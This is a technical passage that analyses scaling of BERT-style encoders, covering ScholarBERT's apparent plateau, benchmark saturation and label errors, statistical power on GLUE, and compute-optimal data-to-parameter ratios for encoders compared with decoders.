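PubMedBERT comes from Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. It has BERT-Base's design, and it trained from scratch on biomedical text only. On five biomedical tasks it beat all seven ScholarBERT models:

| Task | PubMedBERT | Best ScholarBERT score |
|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 89.3 | 87.8 |
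| JNLPBA (molecular biology) | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| NCBI-Disease (diseases) | 87.9 | 85.9 |
| ChemDNER (chemicals) | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| ChemProt (chemical–protein relations) | 91.8 | 90.6 |

On these tasks, an encoder with a third as many parameters as ScholarBERT, and a seventh as many as ScholarBERT-XL, had already passed the level at which ScholarBERT's performance flattened out, so that level was not a limit on BERT-style encoders.

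The result also counts against the explanation Hong and colleagues gave for the bound in the first version, which was the size of the latent space, the vector space in which an encoder represents text. If that size means the length of the vectors, PubMedBERT should have been more limited, because its vectors have 768 numbers, while ScholarBERT's have 1,024 and ScholarBERT-XL's have 1,280.

It is less clear why PubMedBERT did better. A plausible reason is that its training text matched the tests more closely. All five datasets consist of labelled abstracts, and PubMedBERT's training text includes millions of abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. A shortage of biomedical text in ScholarBERT's corpus is unlikely to be the reason. If articles in all fields are about equally long, the full corpus holds some 100 billion tokens of biomedicine, six times PubMedBERT's total.

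PubMedBERT's vocabulary may also have helped. The drug name "naloxone" is a single token for PubMedBERT, while BERT's tokeniser splits it into four. But ScholarBERT has its own scientific vocabulary, so this advantage was probably smaller against ScholarBERT than against BERT.

PubMedBERT averages 76.1 on the named-entity recognition tasks, slightly below the best ScholarBERT, but only because it scored 69.7 on school science exam questions, where the ScholarBERT models scored 81 to 83. Without that task, PubMedBERT averages 77.0 and the best ScholarBERT 75.5.

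A second counterexample, from outside biomedicine, is BERT-Large, which is exactly ScholarBERT's size but was trained on general text. It scored 80.1 on SciERC relations, while ScholarBERT scored 76.2 with the full scientific corpus. A network of that design can therefore do better than ScholarBERT did, and some part of ScholarBERT's training recipe, or of the way it adapted to fine-tuning, must have lowered its score.

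The study's tables are consistent with an upper bound at the best score of any model tested, including PubMedBERT, but there is no evidence for that bound. Hong and colleagues used the existing PubMedBERT and did not try a larger or longer-trained version. Gu and colleagues write that BERT-Large's size "appears to yield improved performance" in some preliminary experiments, but they left a proper test for later.

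### The explanations in the published version

Hong and colleagues dropped the claim of an upper bound and the latent-space explanation without comment. They kept the first version's explanations about the power of fine-tuning and the limitations of the test sets, and added that the ScholarBERT models were small for so large a corpus. They also concede that 770 million parameters may be too few to demonstrate scaling laws.

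Fine-tuning can hide small differences in pretraining. To test how much it can make up for, the ScholarBERT study fine-tuned checkpoints from several points in pretraining for either 5 or 75 passes over the labelled data. After the full 33,000 steps of pretraining, the 70 extra passes added only 0.39 points. The checkpoint from about 900 steps gained around 8% from them, but it still scored 19.9 points below the fully pretrained model fine-tuned for 5 passes. That gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the learning rate was still warming up at 900 steps, but it is large enough to show that fine-tuning can't fully replace pretraining.

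The argument about model size is weaker. Hong and colleagues suggest that the corpus may have saturated ScholarBERT-XL because its training loss dropped rapidly only over the first 10,000 steps. But loss falls fastest at the start of almost any training run. ScholarBERT-XL processed somewhere between 290 and 470 training tokens per parameter, and RoBERTa was still improving on some tasks at about 5,900. If a lack of capacity had limited performance, one would also expect the larger model to benefit more from the extra text, but it benefited less on the name-finding tasks.

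That leaves the test sets, and an accident during the project gives some reason to doubt them. The first vocabulary that Hong and colleagues built from the full corpus lacked "the", "is" and "for". The tokeniser software stored its counts as 32-bit integers, which overflow at about 4.3 billion, and fragments such as "th" occurred more often than that in the corpus. They fixed the software and built a correct vocabulary, but models trained with the faulty one scored about the same. The fault may have done little harm, because an encoder can piece "the" together from smaller tokens. But the scores would also be similar if the tasks were barely sensitive to the quality of pretraining.

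Other scientific tasks separate encoders far more sharply. *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (Dong, Lyu and Ke, 2024) compared encoders of BERT-Base's design on sorting arXiv abstracts into 172 subfields. BERT scored 44.5, SciBERT, which trained on biomedical and computer science papers, scored 57.0, and the paper's own AnnualBERT, which trained on arXiv papers, scored 58.2. On SciCite, a standard task of working out why one paper cites another, the three models were within 1.2 points of each other. Training on the right kind of paper raises scores on the subfield task, but nobody has used the task to compare corpus sizes. Still, the comparison shows that a flat result on one set of scientific tasks need not carry over to another.

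Dong and colleagues describe the ScholarBERT study as observing that performance on scientific tasks saturates with more training data, larger models or longer training. The published claim is only that none of these brought significant or consistent improvement across the tasks. The relation-extraction scores contradict the claim that performance saturates with larger models.

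## How far the benchmarks can show a gain

A better encoder does not always get a better score. ScholarBERT's test sets may have been too weak to show differences in pretraining, and the same could be true of GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and BEIR, which supply most of the evidence for a plateau. Scores may already be close to the maximum, random variation may be larger than the gain, or fine-tuning may teach an encoder so much from labelled examples that its pretraining hardly matters.

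All three problems affect GLUE, especially its smaller tasks. But they cannot explain why a small encoder levels off below a larger one on the same test. Some encoders that score almost the same on GLUE also get clearly different scores on some harder tests.

### Human scores

The best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at its launch to 83.9 in May 2019. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how much higher people could score. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, collected five answers for each of up to 500 test items, and took the majority answer. The human average was 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT-Large.

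Recent encoders have passed that level. The table leaves out WNLI, the ninth task, and uses one metric per task. The ModernBERT scores come from Dervishi and colleagues' list. They are for the larger version and were measured on development data, so the comparison is approximate.

| Task | Humans | BERT-Large | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 71.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 97.1 |
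| MRPC | 80.8 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| QQP | 80.4 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| MNLI | 92.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 |
| Mean | 86.9 | 83.4 | 90.5 |

An encoder can exceed the human score by learning a dataset's labelling habits from far more examples than the crowdworkers had. ModernBERT's lead is largest on QQP, which has 364,000 training examples. Nangia and Bowman could not write concise instructions that matched QQP's labels. When they fine-tuned BERT-Large on only 1,000 examples, its accuracy on QQP fell to 77.8%, below the human score.

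Unclear items also made the human lead over BERT-Large look smaller. On items where all five crowdworkers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT-Large 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, also became saturated. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE's. The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests, including one reading task by 7.8 points. Those systems included PaLM, a decoder with 540 billion parameters, so the ranking is better evidence about the benchmark than about BERT-scale encoders.

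The human baselines are also weak. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 items, while the systems answered the whole test set. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour.

Many items may also be so easy that good and mediocre encoders both get them right. Declerck and colleagues describe inference datasets on which a model does surprisingly well without seeing the first of the two sentences, because words such as "not" in the second predict the answer. An encoder that relies on such cues gets those items right however well or badly it was pretrained. On items designed so that the cues don't help, BERT's accuracy fell to chance or below.

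### Wrong and disputed labels

If some of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect encoder will score below 100. Declerck and colleagues found a wrong answer in SuperGLUE to the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The reference answer is yes, although according to the passage shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

Other labels are open to dispute. In one RTE item, the first sentence says that most Pacific countries have very few women in parliament, and the second says that women are poorly represented in parliament. The reference label is entailment, but a careful reader could object that the first sentence covers only one region. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement on 500 MNLI items. Their annotators explained each label they chose and then judged whether the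 explanations were valid. When two labels both have a valid explanation, even a perfect reader will sometimes choose the one that is marked wrong.

Estimates of the label error rate vary widely. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average of 3.3% across ten commonly used datasets. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked samples of 160 items from four datasets outside GLUE and found error rates from 6.2%, on a paraphrase task, to 21.2%, on a dialogue task. Experts rechecked only the items on which language models disagreed with the label, so the check would have missed any wrong label that the models agreed with.

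Suppose that 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the encoder's own mistakes. If a is the encoder's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels, its measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a fraction e of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, independently of the encoder's mistakes, an encoder with true accuracy a has an expected score of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. The first term counts correct answers with correct labels, and the second counts wrong answers that match wrong labels. With e = 0.05, a perfect encoder scores 95%, and an encoder with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%. Label errors at this rate shrink gains only slightly, since each point of real improvement still adds 0.9 points to the score.

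Label errors mainly make the remaining room for improvement look larger than it is. An encoder that scores 91% has a true accuracy of 95.6%, and five of its nine points of apparent error would remain even if it were perfect. If a larger encoder made 10% fewer real mistakes, the score would rise by only 0.4 points, not the 0.9 that someone unaware of the label errors would expect.

An encoder can score above the limit set by wrong test labels, because the training labels often contain the same kinds of error and the encoder can learn to reproduce them. ModernBERT scores 97.1% on SST-2, so either fewer than 5% of the test labels are wrong or ModernBERT has learned some of the errors.

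Park and colleagues' 150-million-parameter encoder stopped improving with more text, but their 1.3-billion-parameter encoder scored about 3 points higher on the same GLUE items, at both 15% and 50% masking. The smaller encoder's score could therefore have risen by at least that much, so neither label errors nor a limit on the possible score can explain why it stopped improving. This argument does not apply to the larger encoder, because it may be close to the highest possible score on several tasks.

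### The margin of error on GLUE

Dervishi and colleagues estimated the margin of error on their GLUE scores with a bootstrap. They drew a new test set of the same size at random from the existing results, with some items repeated and others left out, and recalculated the score. They did this 1,000 times, using results from five fine-tuning runs, and reported the range that contained 95% of the scores.

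Dervishi and colleagues' 130-billion-token encoder averages 88.1 on GLUE, with a range of 85.6 to 90.6 that includes both NeoBERT's 88.8 and ModernBERT's 90.5. They conclude that GLUE is saturated and that its scores fluctuate too much to separate the three encoders, and they rely mainly on MTEB instead.

Their range probably overstates the uncertainty. Its ends are the averages of the eight tasks' lower and upper ends, so it would be right only if all eight scores came out low, or high, together. The tasks use different items, so their errors should be largely independent and partly cancel out. In that case the margin is about 1.2 points either way, and the range of 86.9 to 89.3 still includes NeoBERT but not ModernBERT.

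CoLA accounts for about 60% of the remaining variance. Its scores range from 57.6 to 71.9, while MNLI's range from 88.5 to 89.6. Scores on the largest tasks can therefore be better evidence of a small gain than the overall average.

### How many items a one-point gain requires

Card and colleagues examined the statistical power of such comparisons, which is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for a power of at least 80%. When two encoders answer the same items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to rank them.

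Suppose one encoder has an accuracy of 90% and another 91%:

1. Card and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers of high-scoring GLUE models. It predicts that these two encoders will both be right or both be wrong on about 93.3% of items.
2. On the other 6.7%, only one is right. The better encoder wins on about 3.85% of all items and the worse one on 2.85%, which gives the difference of one point.
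3. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of items needed is roughly 7.85 × d / g², where d is the share of items on which only one encoder is right and g is the gain. Here that is 7.85 × 0.067 / 0.01², or about 5,300.

Detecting a half-point gain would take about 20,000 items. Many GLUE tasks have far fewer, particularly in the development sets that Park and colleagues and Dervishi and colleagues both used. The table applies the same calculation to five of these tasks, assuming the weaker encoder scores 90%. The MRPC item count comes from *ElaLoRA* (2025) and the others from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

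| Task | Development items | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 4.9 |
| MRPC | 408 | 3.9 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 2.6 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 1.0 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 0.7 |

Doubling an encoder's parameters typically adds a point or two at most, a gain that a single comparison of two fixed encoders on RTE or MRPC is unlikely to detect. Scores also vary between repeated pretraining runs, which makes it even harder to tell whether a training method has improved.

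Low statistical power can also exaggerate gains. Card and colleagues give the example of a real two-point gain on a 500-item test where the two models agree on 90% of items. The gain would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time, and in those cases it would appear nearly twice its real size. With 2,000 items, power would be nearly 80% and the exaggeration only about 10%. If researchers mainly publish significant gains, some early improvements from scaling may look larger than they were, and the later slowdown may look sharper than it was.

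Random variation is a weaker explanation for a long flat stretch like the one in Park and colleagues' runs. It moves scores up as well as down, so a substantial gain should still show up as a trend over several test points.

### Fine-tuning on large labelled datasets

Pretraining helps most when labelled examples are scarce. In *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020) compared BERT-type models with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time and that they trained from scratch. On several text classification tasks, the gap in accuracy narrowed to within 1% as the number of labelled examples grew into the millions. If pretraining adds less than a point in total on such a task, improving it is unlikely to add much measurable accuracy.

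Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in translation. They pretrained a T5 encoder-decoder with 3 billion parameters on increasing amounts of text. For English to German, they then fine-tuned it on 6 million, 31 million or 3 billion tokens of translations. More pretraining text improved translation most when there was little translation data. With 3 billion tokens of translations, quality was roughly constant regardless of the amount of pretraining text, and little or no better than without pretraining.

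GLUE's training sets are much smaller than BERT's pretraining text, but the amount of labelled data still has a large effect on scores. BERT-Large scored 61.8% on MNLI when Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it on 500 examples, 76.4% on 5,000 and 86.7% on all 393,000.

Pretraining still matters even with 393,000 labelled examples. When Dervishi and colleagues increased the pretraining text from 1.3 billion to 130 billion tokens, accuracy on MNLI rose by 11.1 points. On QQP, which has nearly as many labelled examples, it rose by only 2.7 points, so the number of labelled examples cannot be the only thing that determines how much pretraining helps.

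Fine-tuning may have hidden some of the benefit of further pretraining in Park and colleagues' tests. They fine-tuned each encoder on MNLI's 393,000 examples before fine-tuning it on the small tasks RTE, MRPC and STS-B. For BEIR, they fine-tuned on 1.25 million labelled search examples. Training only a probe on the frozen encoder would limit what the labelled data could change and might detect smaller differences in pretraining.

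One experiment partly supports this explanation. When the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder was given five solved multiple-choice questions before each new one, without fine-tuning, its accuracy kept improving as pretraining continued. After fine-tuning on about 480,000 labelled examples, its accuracy levelled off. But a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder kept improving after the same fine-tuning, so the labelled data alone cannot have caused the encoder's plateau.

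### Tests that still separate encoders

Encoders with nearly identical GLUE scores can differ greatly on harder tests. Park and colleagues used RAR-b, which turns reasoning problems into searches. An encoder has to find the correct solution to a programming problem among 301,000 candidates, or to a maths problem among 389,000. They also used LongEmbed, which tests search in documents of up to 32,000 tokens.

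| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | GLUE | BEIR | RAR-b code | RAR-b maths | LongEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 355 | 88.9 | 42.8 | 20.3 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| NeoBERT | 222 | 89.0 | 42.9 | 17.3 | 33.4 | 32.4 |
| LFM2.5-Encoder | 355 | 89.2 | 47.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 71.7 |
| UltraBERT | 152 | 89.5 | 45.2 | 39.1 | 55.4 | 72.0 |

The four encoders score within 0.6 points of each other on GLUE but differ by up to 21.8 points on RAR-b's code problems and 39.8 on LongEmbed. Random variation could not plausibly produce the two larger gaps, so the close GLUE scores don't mean that all modern encoders have become equally good.

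These differences do not show that more text would help, though. RoBERTa and NeoBERT both trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so their low scores probably have other causes. RoBERTa trained on books, news, web pages and stories, while 14% of UltraBERT's training text is code. On LongEmbed, Park and colleagues cut each document to the longest text the encoder could process, about 512 tokens for RoBERTa. That limit explains at most part of RoBERTa's low score, since NeoBERT can process 4,096 tokens and scores about the same.

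Comparing two sizes from one family shows more clearly how scores change with scale. Park and colleagues list six families that each have one encoder of 110 to 152 million parameters and another of 334 to 434 million. On average, the larger encoder leads by 1.7 points on GLUE, 1.8 on BEIR, 3.6 on RAR-b's maths problems and 5.8 on its code problems. The gain on code is 7% of the points still available, against 14% on GLUE, but a difference of 5.8 points is usually easier to distinguish from noise than one of 1.7. The average gain on LongEmbed is only 0.8 points, even though scores there are well below the maximum.

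Park and colleagues did not report RAR-b scores for the 8.8-trillion-token runs. They would not need any more training to find out whether the plateau extends to RAR-b, because that test uses the same fine-tuned models as BEIR.

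## Scaling laws for pretraining loss in encoders and decoders

Pretraining loss can show gains too small to detect with GLUE, because it is averaged over a very large number of predictions and needs no fine-tuning. Encoder loss has not plateaued. It falls smoothly as compute increases, as decoder loss does, though somewhat more slowly.

Encoders and decoders differ more in how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens. An encoder reaches its lowest loss with a smaller model than a decoder and roughly twice as many tokens, or perhaps up to five times as many at large budgets. The best-known estimate of the difference, a factor of 10 to 100, is too high.

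### The decoder results

Kaplan and colleagues trained decoders of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Besides the power laws for loss, they worked out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more tokens. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 decoders, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, each increasing about 3.2-fold when compute increases tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much compute as Gopher, an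 earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement to three factors: the compute used by the last layer, the length of the learning-rate warm-up, and optimiser settings that need to change with model size. After they corrected for these, their results agreed very closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' split between parameters and training text was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times for one on the scale of PaLM.

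Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with the two-input formula that Dervishi and colleagues later applied to encoders. In its usual notation, the floor is E and the exponents are α and β:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a decoder, E should equal the unpredictability of the text itself, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to the limited number of training tokens. The constants A and B scale these two terms.

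The first published coefficients were wrong. They implied that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods in the same paper pointed to about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla actually used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the errors worse. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new fit is

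L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also tested the original analysis against various changes and confirmed its guidance.

The formula explains Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. With the corrected coefficients, limited size adds 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited training data adds 0.13, while each adds about 0.08 to Chinchilla's. The predicted total is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla removes about a seventh of the reducible loss with hardly any extra compute.

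The formula is still an approximation, and it assumes that each of the two shortages adds to the loss independently. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents with a link between model size and data like the one Kaplan and colleagues used. The resulting formula predicted held-out losses more accurately on most of the paper's tests.

### Eight compute budgets for encoders

Dervishi and colleagues repeated this kind of study for encoders trained by masked language modelling, with a masking ratio of 20%. They measured size by F, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per token, instead of by the parameter count:

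F = 6N + 12 × layers × sequence length × width

Here N excludes the vocabulary table. The second term is the compute used by attention, which is too large to ignore in small models. Total compute is then C = F × D.

The study went as follows:

1. They ran 512 short experiments with varying model sizes, token counts, learning rates and batch sizes. The best learning rate fell with compute and the best batch size rose, but many combinations worked about equally well.
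2. They chose eight compute budgets from 5.6 × 10¹⁶ to 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even the largest is only about a ninth of BERT-Large's nominal training compute.
3. For each budget they trained 16 to 21 encoders that split the compute differently, from large models with few tokens to small models with many. The ratio D/F ranged from 1 to 100, or from 1 to 30 at the largest budget.
4. They plotted the final loss against F for each budget and fitted a parabola. The loss is high at both ends, where either the model is too small or the training too short, and lowest somewhere between.
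5. They took the best run at each budget, the one closest to the bottom of the parabola, and fitted power laws through these eight points.

Training never repeated any text, so the training loss could serve as an estimate of the loss on new text. Under the power laws, the best number of operations per token (F) grows with compute (C) as C^0.46, and the best number of training tokens (D) grows as C^0.54. With ten times the compute, the best training run therefore uses 2.9 times as many operations per token and 3.5 times as many tokens.

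### Deriving the best split from the formula

Dervishi and colleagues also fitted the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to the same runs, replacing N with F. Readers can calculate the best split directly from the fitted coefficients.

Since D = C/F, the loss at a fixed budget depends on F alone:

L = E + A × F^(−α) + B × (C/F)^(−β)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to F is zero. Multiplying through by F gives

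αA × F^(−α) = βB × D^(−β)

The left side measures how much the loss would fall if the model had slightly more parameters, and the right side measures how much it would fall with the same percentage increase in tokens. The two are equal at the best split between parameters and tokens. Under the corrected decoder fit, they are almost equal for Chinchilla, but for Gopher the right side is nearly three times the left, so extra tokens would have helped Gopher far more than extra parameters.

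Solving for F and D gives

F = n × C^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/n) × C^(α/(α+β)), where n = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

and the best ratio of tokens to operations per token is

D/F = (1/n²) × C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the ratio stays constant and both inputs grow as the square root of compute. If α is larger, as in the encoder fit, the ratio rises with compute. At the best F and D, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

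The table compares the encoder fit with Besiroglu and colleagues' fit for decoders.

| | Decoders | Encoders |
|---|---|---|
| α, the exponent for size | 0.348 | 0.326 |
| β, the exponent for tokens | 0.366 | 0.236 |
| Size-related loss removed by doubling the size | 21% | 20% |
| Token-related loss removed by doubling the tokens | 22% | 15% |
| Reducible loss left after ten times the compute | 66% | 73% |

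Encoders and decoders benefit about equally from added size, but encoders benefit less from each doubling of training tokens. Encoders still need more tokens than decoders because the part of their loss that depends on tokens shrinks more slowly. It stays large for longer, so it is worth devoting more of the training budget to reducing it. The irreducible losses of the two are not comparable, because predicting a masked word from the context on both sides is a different task from predicting the next word.

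### The prediction for a larger run

Dervishi and colleagues also fitted a power law directly to the reducible loss of their best runs. The exponent was about −0.125 ± 0.025, so ten times the compute leaves 75% of the reducible loss, close to the 73% from the formula. Returns diminish steeply but show no sign of a plateau, and halving the reducible loss takes 2⁸ = 256 times the compute.

They then trained an encoder with a billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, using about as much compute as NeoBERT and roughly 100 times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss matched the power law's prediction. This is good evidence that the trend continues well past the sizes at which they measured it, although it rests on a single run.

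These fits are too imprecise to determine how close encoders are to the irreducible loss, E. Dervishi and colleagues estimate E at 0.44, with a margin of error from about 0.22 to 0.87. That range is wider than the entire reducible loss at NeoBERT's compute, which the formula puts at about 0.55 for the best split.

### Tokens per parameter

Ratios of tokens to operations per token (D/F) are hard to compare with the usual figures for decoders, which are given in tokens per parameter. If attention required no operations, F would be 6N, where N is the number of parameters, and Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would be a D/F of 3.3. In the encoders here, attention raises F to about 7N, so multiplying D/F by 7 gives a rough number of tokens per parameter.

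Dervishi and colleagues trained OptiBERT, their compute-optimal encoder with 239 million parameters, on 41 billion tokens, or about 170 tokens per parameter. Training took 7.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1.7 billion per token, which gives a D/F of 24.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | D/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (decoder) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 3.3 |
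| OptiBERT | 239 million | 41 billion | 170 | 24 |
| ModernBERT | 352 million | 2.0 trillion | 5,700 | 810 |
| NeoBERT | 198 million | 2.0 trillion | 10,000 | 1,400 |

### How much more text an encoder needs

Dervishi and colleagues make two claims that do not follow from their fits. Their main claim is that the best data-to-model ratio is 10 to 100 times larger for encoders than for decoders. They also say that, at fixed compute, encoders need 10 to 100 times more data, or equivalently 10 to 100 times fewer parameters.

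The parabolas give a best ratio of 10 to 20 for budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²² operations, while the formula's coefficients give about 15 at the lowest budget and 98 at the highest. So "10 to 100" describes the encoder ratio. Dividing it by the decoder ratio of about 3, which the paper also gives, produces the multiple over decoders.

Because C = F × D, raising D/F by a factor of k at fixed compute multiplies D by √k and divides F by √k. Even a ratio 100 times that of a decoder would therefore mean only ten times the tokens.

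| Estimate | Best D/F | Multiple of the decoder ratio | Tokens relative to a decoder at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders, parabolas | 10 to 20 | 3 to 6 | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| Encoders, fitted formula | 15 to 98 | 5 to 29 | 2.2 to 5.4 times |
| Encoders, 2026 follow-up | about 15 | 4.5 | 2.1 times |
| Masked diffusion models | about 16 | 4.7 | 2.2 times |

Two members of the same team and a third researcher followed up with *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026). It puts the compute-optimal ratio at about 15, near the middle of the range from the parabolas.

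The diffusion figure comes from a different team, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. They studied models that write text by filling in masked tokens and, like encoders, let every token attend to both sides. Their budgets went up to 10²¹ operations and their models up to 11 billion parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, they recommend 94 billion training tokens, compared with 20 billion for a decoder of that size. They report that diffusion models need two to five times more data than decoders at equal compute. The table treats F as 6N for diffusion models. These models are an imperfect stand-in for encoders because their training masks anywhere from almost none to almost all of the tokens, but the agreement between the two is reassuring.

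The highest estimates in the table are the least certain because they assume that the ratio keeps rising with compute up to 10²² operations, about 340 times the largest budget in the fit. The exponent for that rise is 0.16 with an uncertainty of 0.18, so it may well be zero. Anyone reproducing the calculation will also find that the paper prints the constant n as 63, about ten times the value implied by its coefficients and shown in its graph.

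*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that fitting parabolas gives systematically biased results when the loss surface is asymmetric or the sampled models are not centred on the minimum. Both conditions could apply here, since α and β differ and the largest budget covered a narrower range of ratios.

The best ratio is hard to locate because the loss barely changes around it. With the encoder exponents, a ratio four times too high or too low raises the reducible loss by about 2%, which about 15% more compute would offset. Whether the best ratio is 20 or 80 therefore matters little in practice. The finding that encoders need somewhat more text is much better established than the size of the difference, and it agrees with what Urbizu and colleagues found with far smaller corpora.

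### Whether masking explains the difference

An encoder learns only from its predictions at masked tokens, which are one in five here, so perhaps the decoder laws would hold for encoders if researchers counted only masked tokens. If so, and if α and β were about equal, the best D/F would be about five times the decoder ratio, or 17. This is in the middle of the range from the parabolas, so the explanation fits well.

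Dervishi and colleagues tested the explanation that only masked tokens count by training 128 encoders at three small budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations, with masking ratios from 5% to 95% and D/F from 1 to 100. The masking ratio affects how hard the pretraining task is, so they could not compare losses and instead fine-tuned each encoder and compared MTEB scores. If the explanation were right, encoders with more masking should have done best at lower values of D/F. They saw no such relationship and rejected the explanation. They also found that larger budgets seemed to favour more masking, with good scores at ratios as high as 80%.

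Masking may still explain much of the difference, because the test was probably too weak to rule it out. Raising the masking ratio from 20% to 80% should reduce the best D/F by a factor of four, but a D/F that is off by that factor raises the reducible loss by only about 2%. Detecting such a small effect through MTEB scores after fine-tuning would take many runs. The paper has about 43 at each budget and sorts them into 36 combinations of masking ratio and D/F, an average of little more than one run per combination.

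### Are ModernBERT and NeoBERT overtrained?

Dervishi and colleagues conclude that leading encoders are "significantly over-trained", and the follow-up repeats the claim. This is clearly right in the sense that a larger encoder than NeoBERT, trained on fewer tokens, would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. At that compute, the best D/F is about 20 according to the parabolas or 81 according to the formula, while NeoBERT's is 1,400.

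They also claim that OptiBERT matches or beats these encoders on MTEB with 40 to 70 times less compute. The table gives scores for four of the seven task types, and averages over all seven types and over the 56 datasets. Both averages can be calculated from the published scores for the seven types. The last column shows a similar encoder from the follow-up, trained with almost the same compute as OptiBERT but on a different web corpus.

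| | OptiBERT | NeoBERT | ModernBERT | Follow-up encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 41 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 50 billion |
| Classification | 67.5 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 62.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 79.7 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 75.8 |
| Clustering | 36.1 | 40.8 | 38.7 | 35.1 |
| Retrieval | 23.3 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| Average over task types | 51.5 | 52.4 | 48.0 | 54.1 |
| Average over datasets | 50.1 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 53.9 |

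Dervishi and colleagues report an average of 51.5 for OptiBERT and 51.3 for NeoBERT, but the first is averaged over task types and the second over datasets. When the averages are calculated the same way, OptiBERT is about a point behind NeoBERT and more than 3 points ahead of ModernBERT. The encoder trained on 130 billion tokens appears to lead NeoBERT for the same reason, but it scores 51.9 to NeoBERT's 52.4 when both are averaged over task types.

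OptiBERT was also fine-tuned differently from the other two models, and the follow-up encoder suggests how much this can matter. That encoder's fine-tuning used search queries from MS MARCO, and it scored 2.6 points higher than OptiBERT on average across task types and almost 20 points higher on retrieval. Some of the difference may come from the different pretraining text, but the 2.6-point gap between these two similar encoders is about three times NeoBERT's lead over OptiBERT. The MTEB comparison therefore cannot establish which model had the better pretraining.

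The longer-trained encoders score higher on GLUE. OptiBERT averages 85.8, NeoBERT 88.8 and ModernBERT 90.5. The order is the same on MNLI, the more precise test (86.6, 88.9 and 90.8). NeoBERT's lead over OptiBERT on MNLI is especially informative because NeoBERT has fewer parameters.

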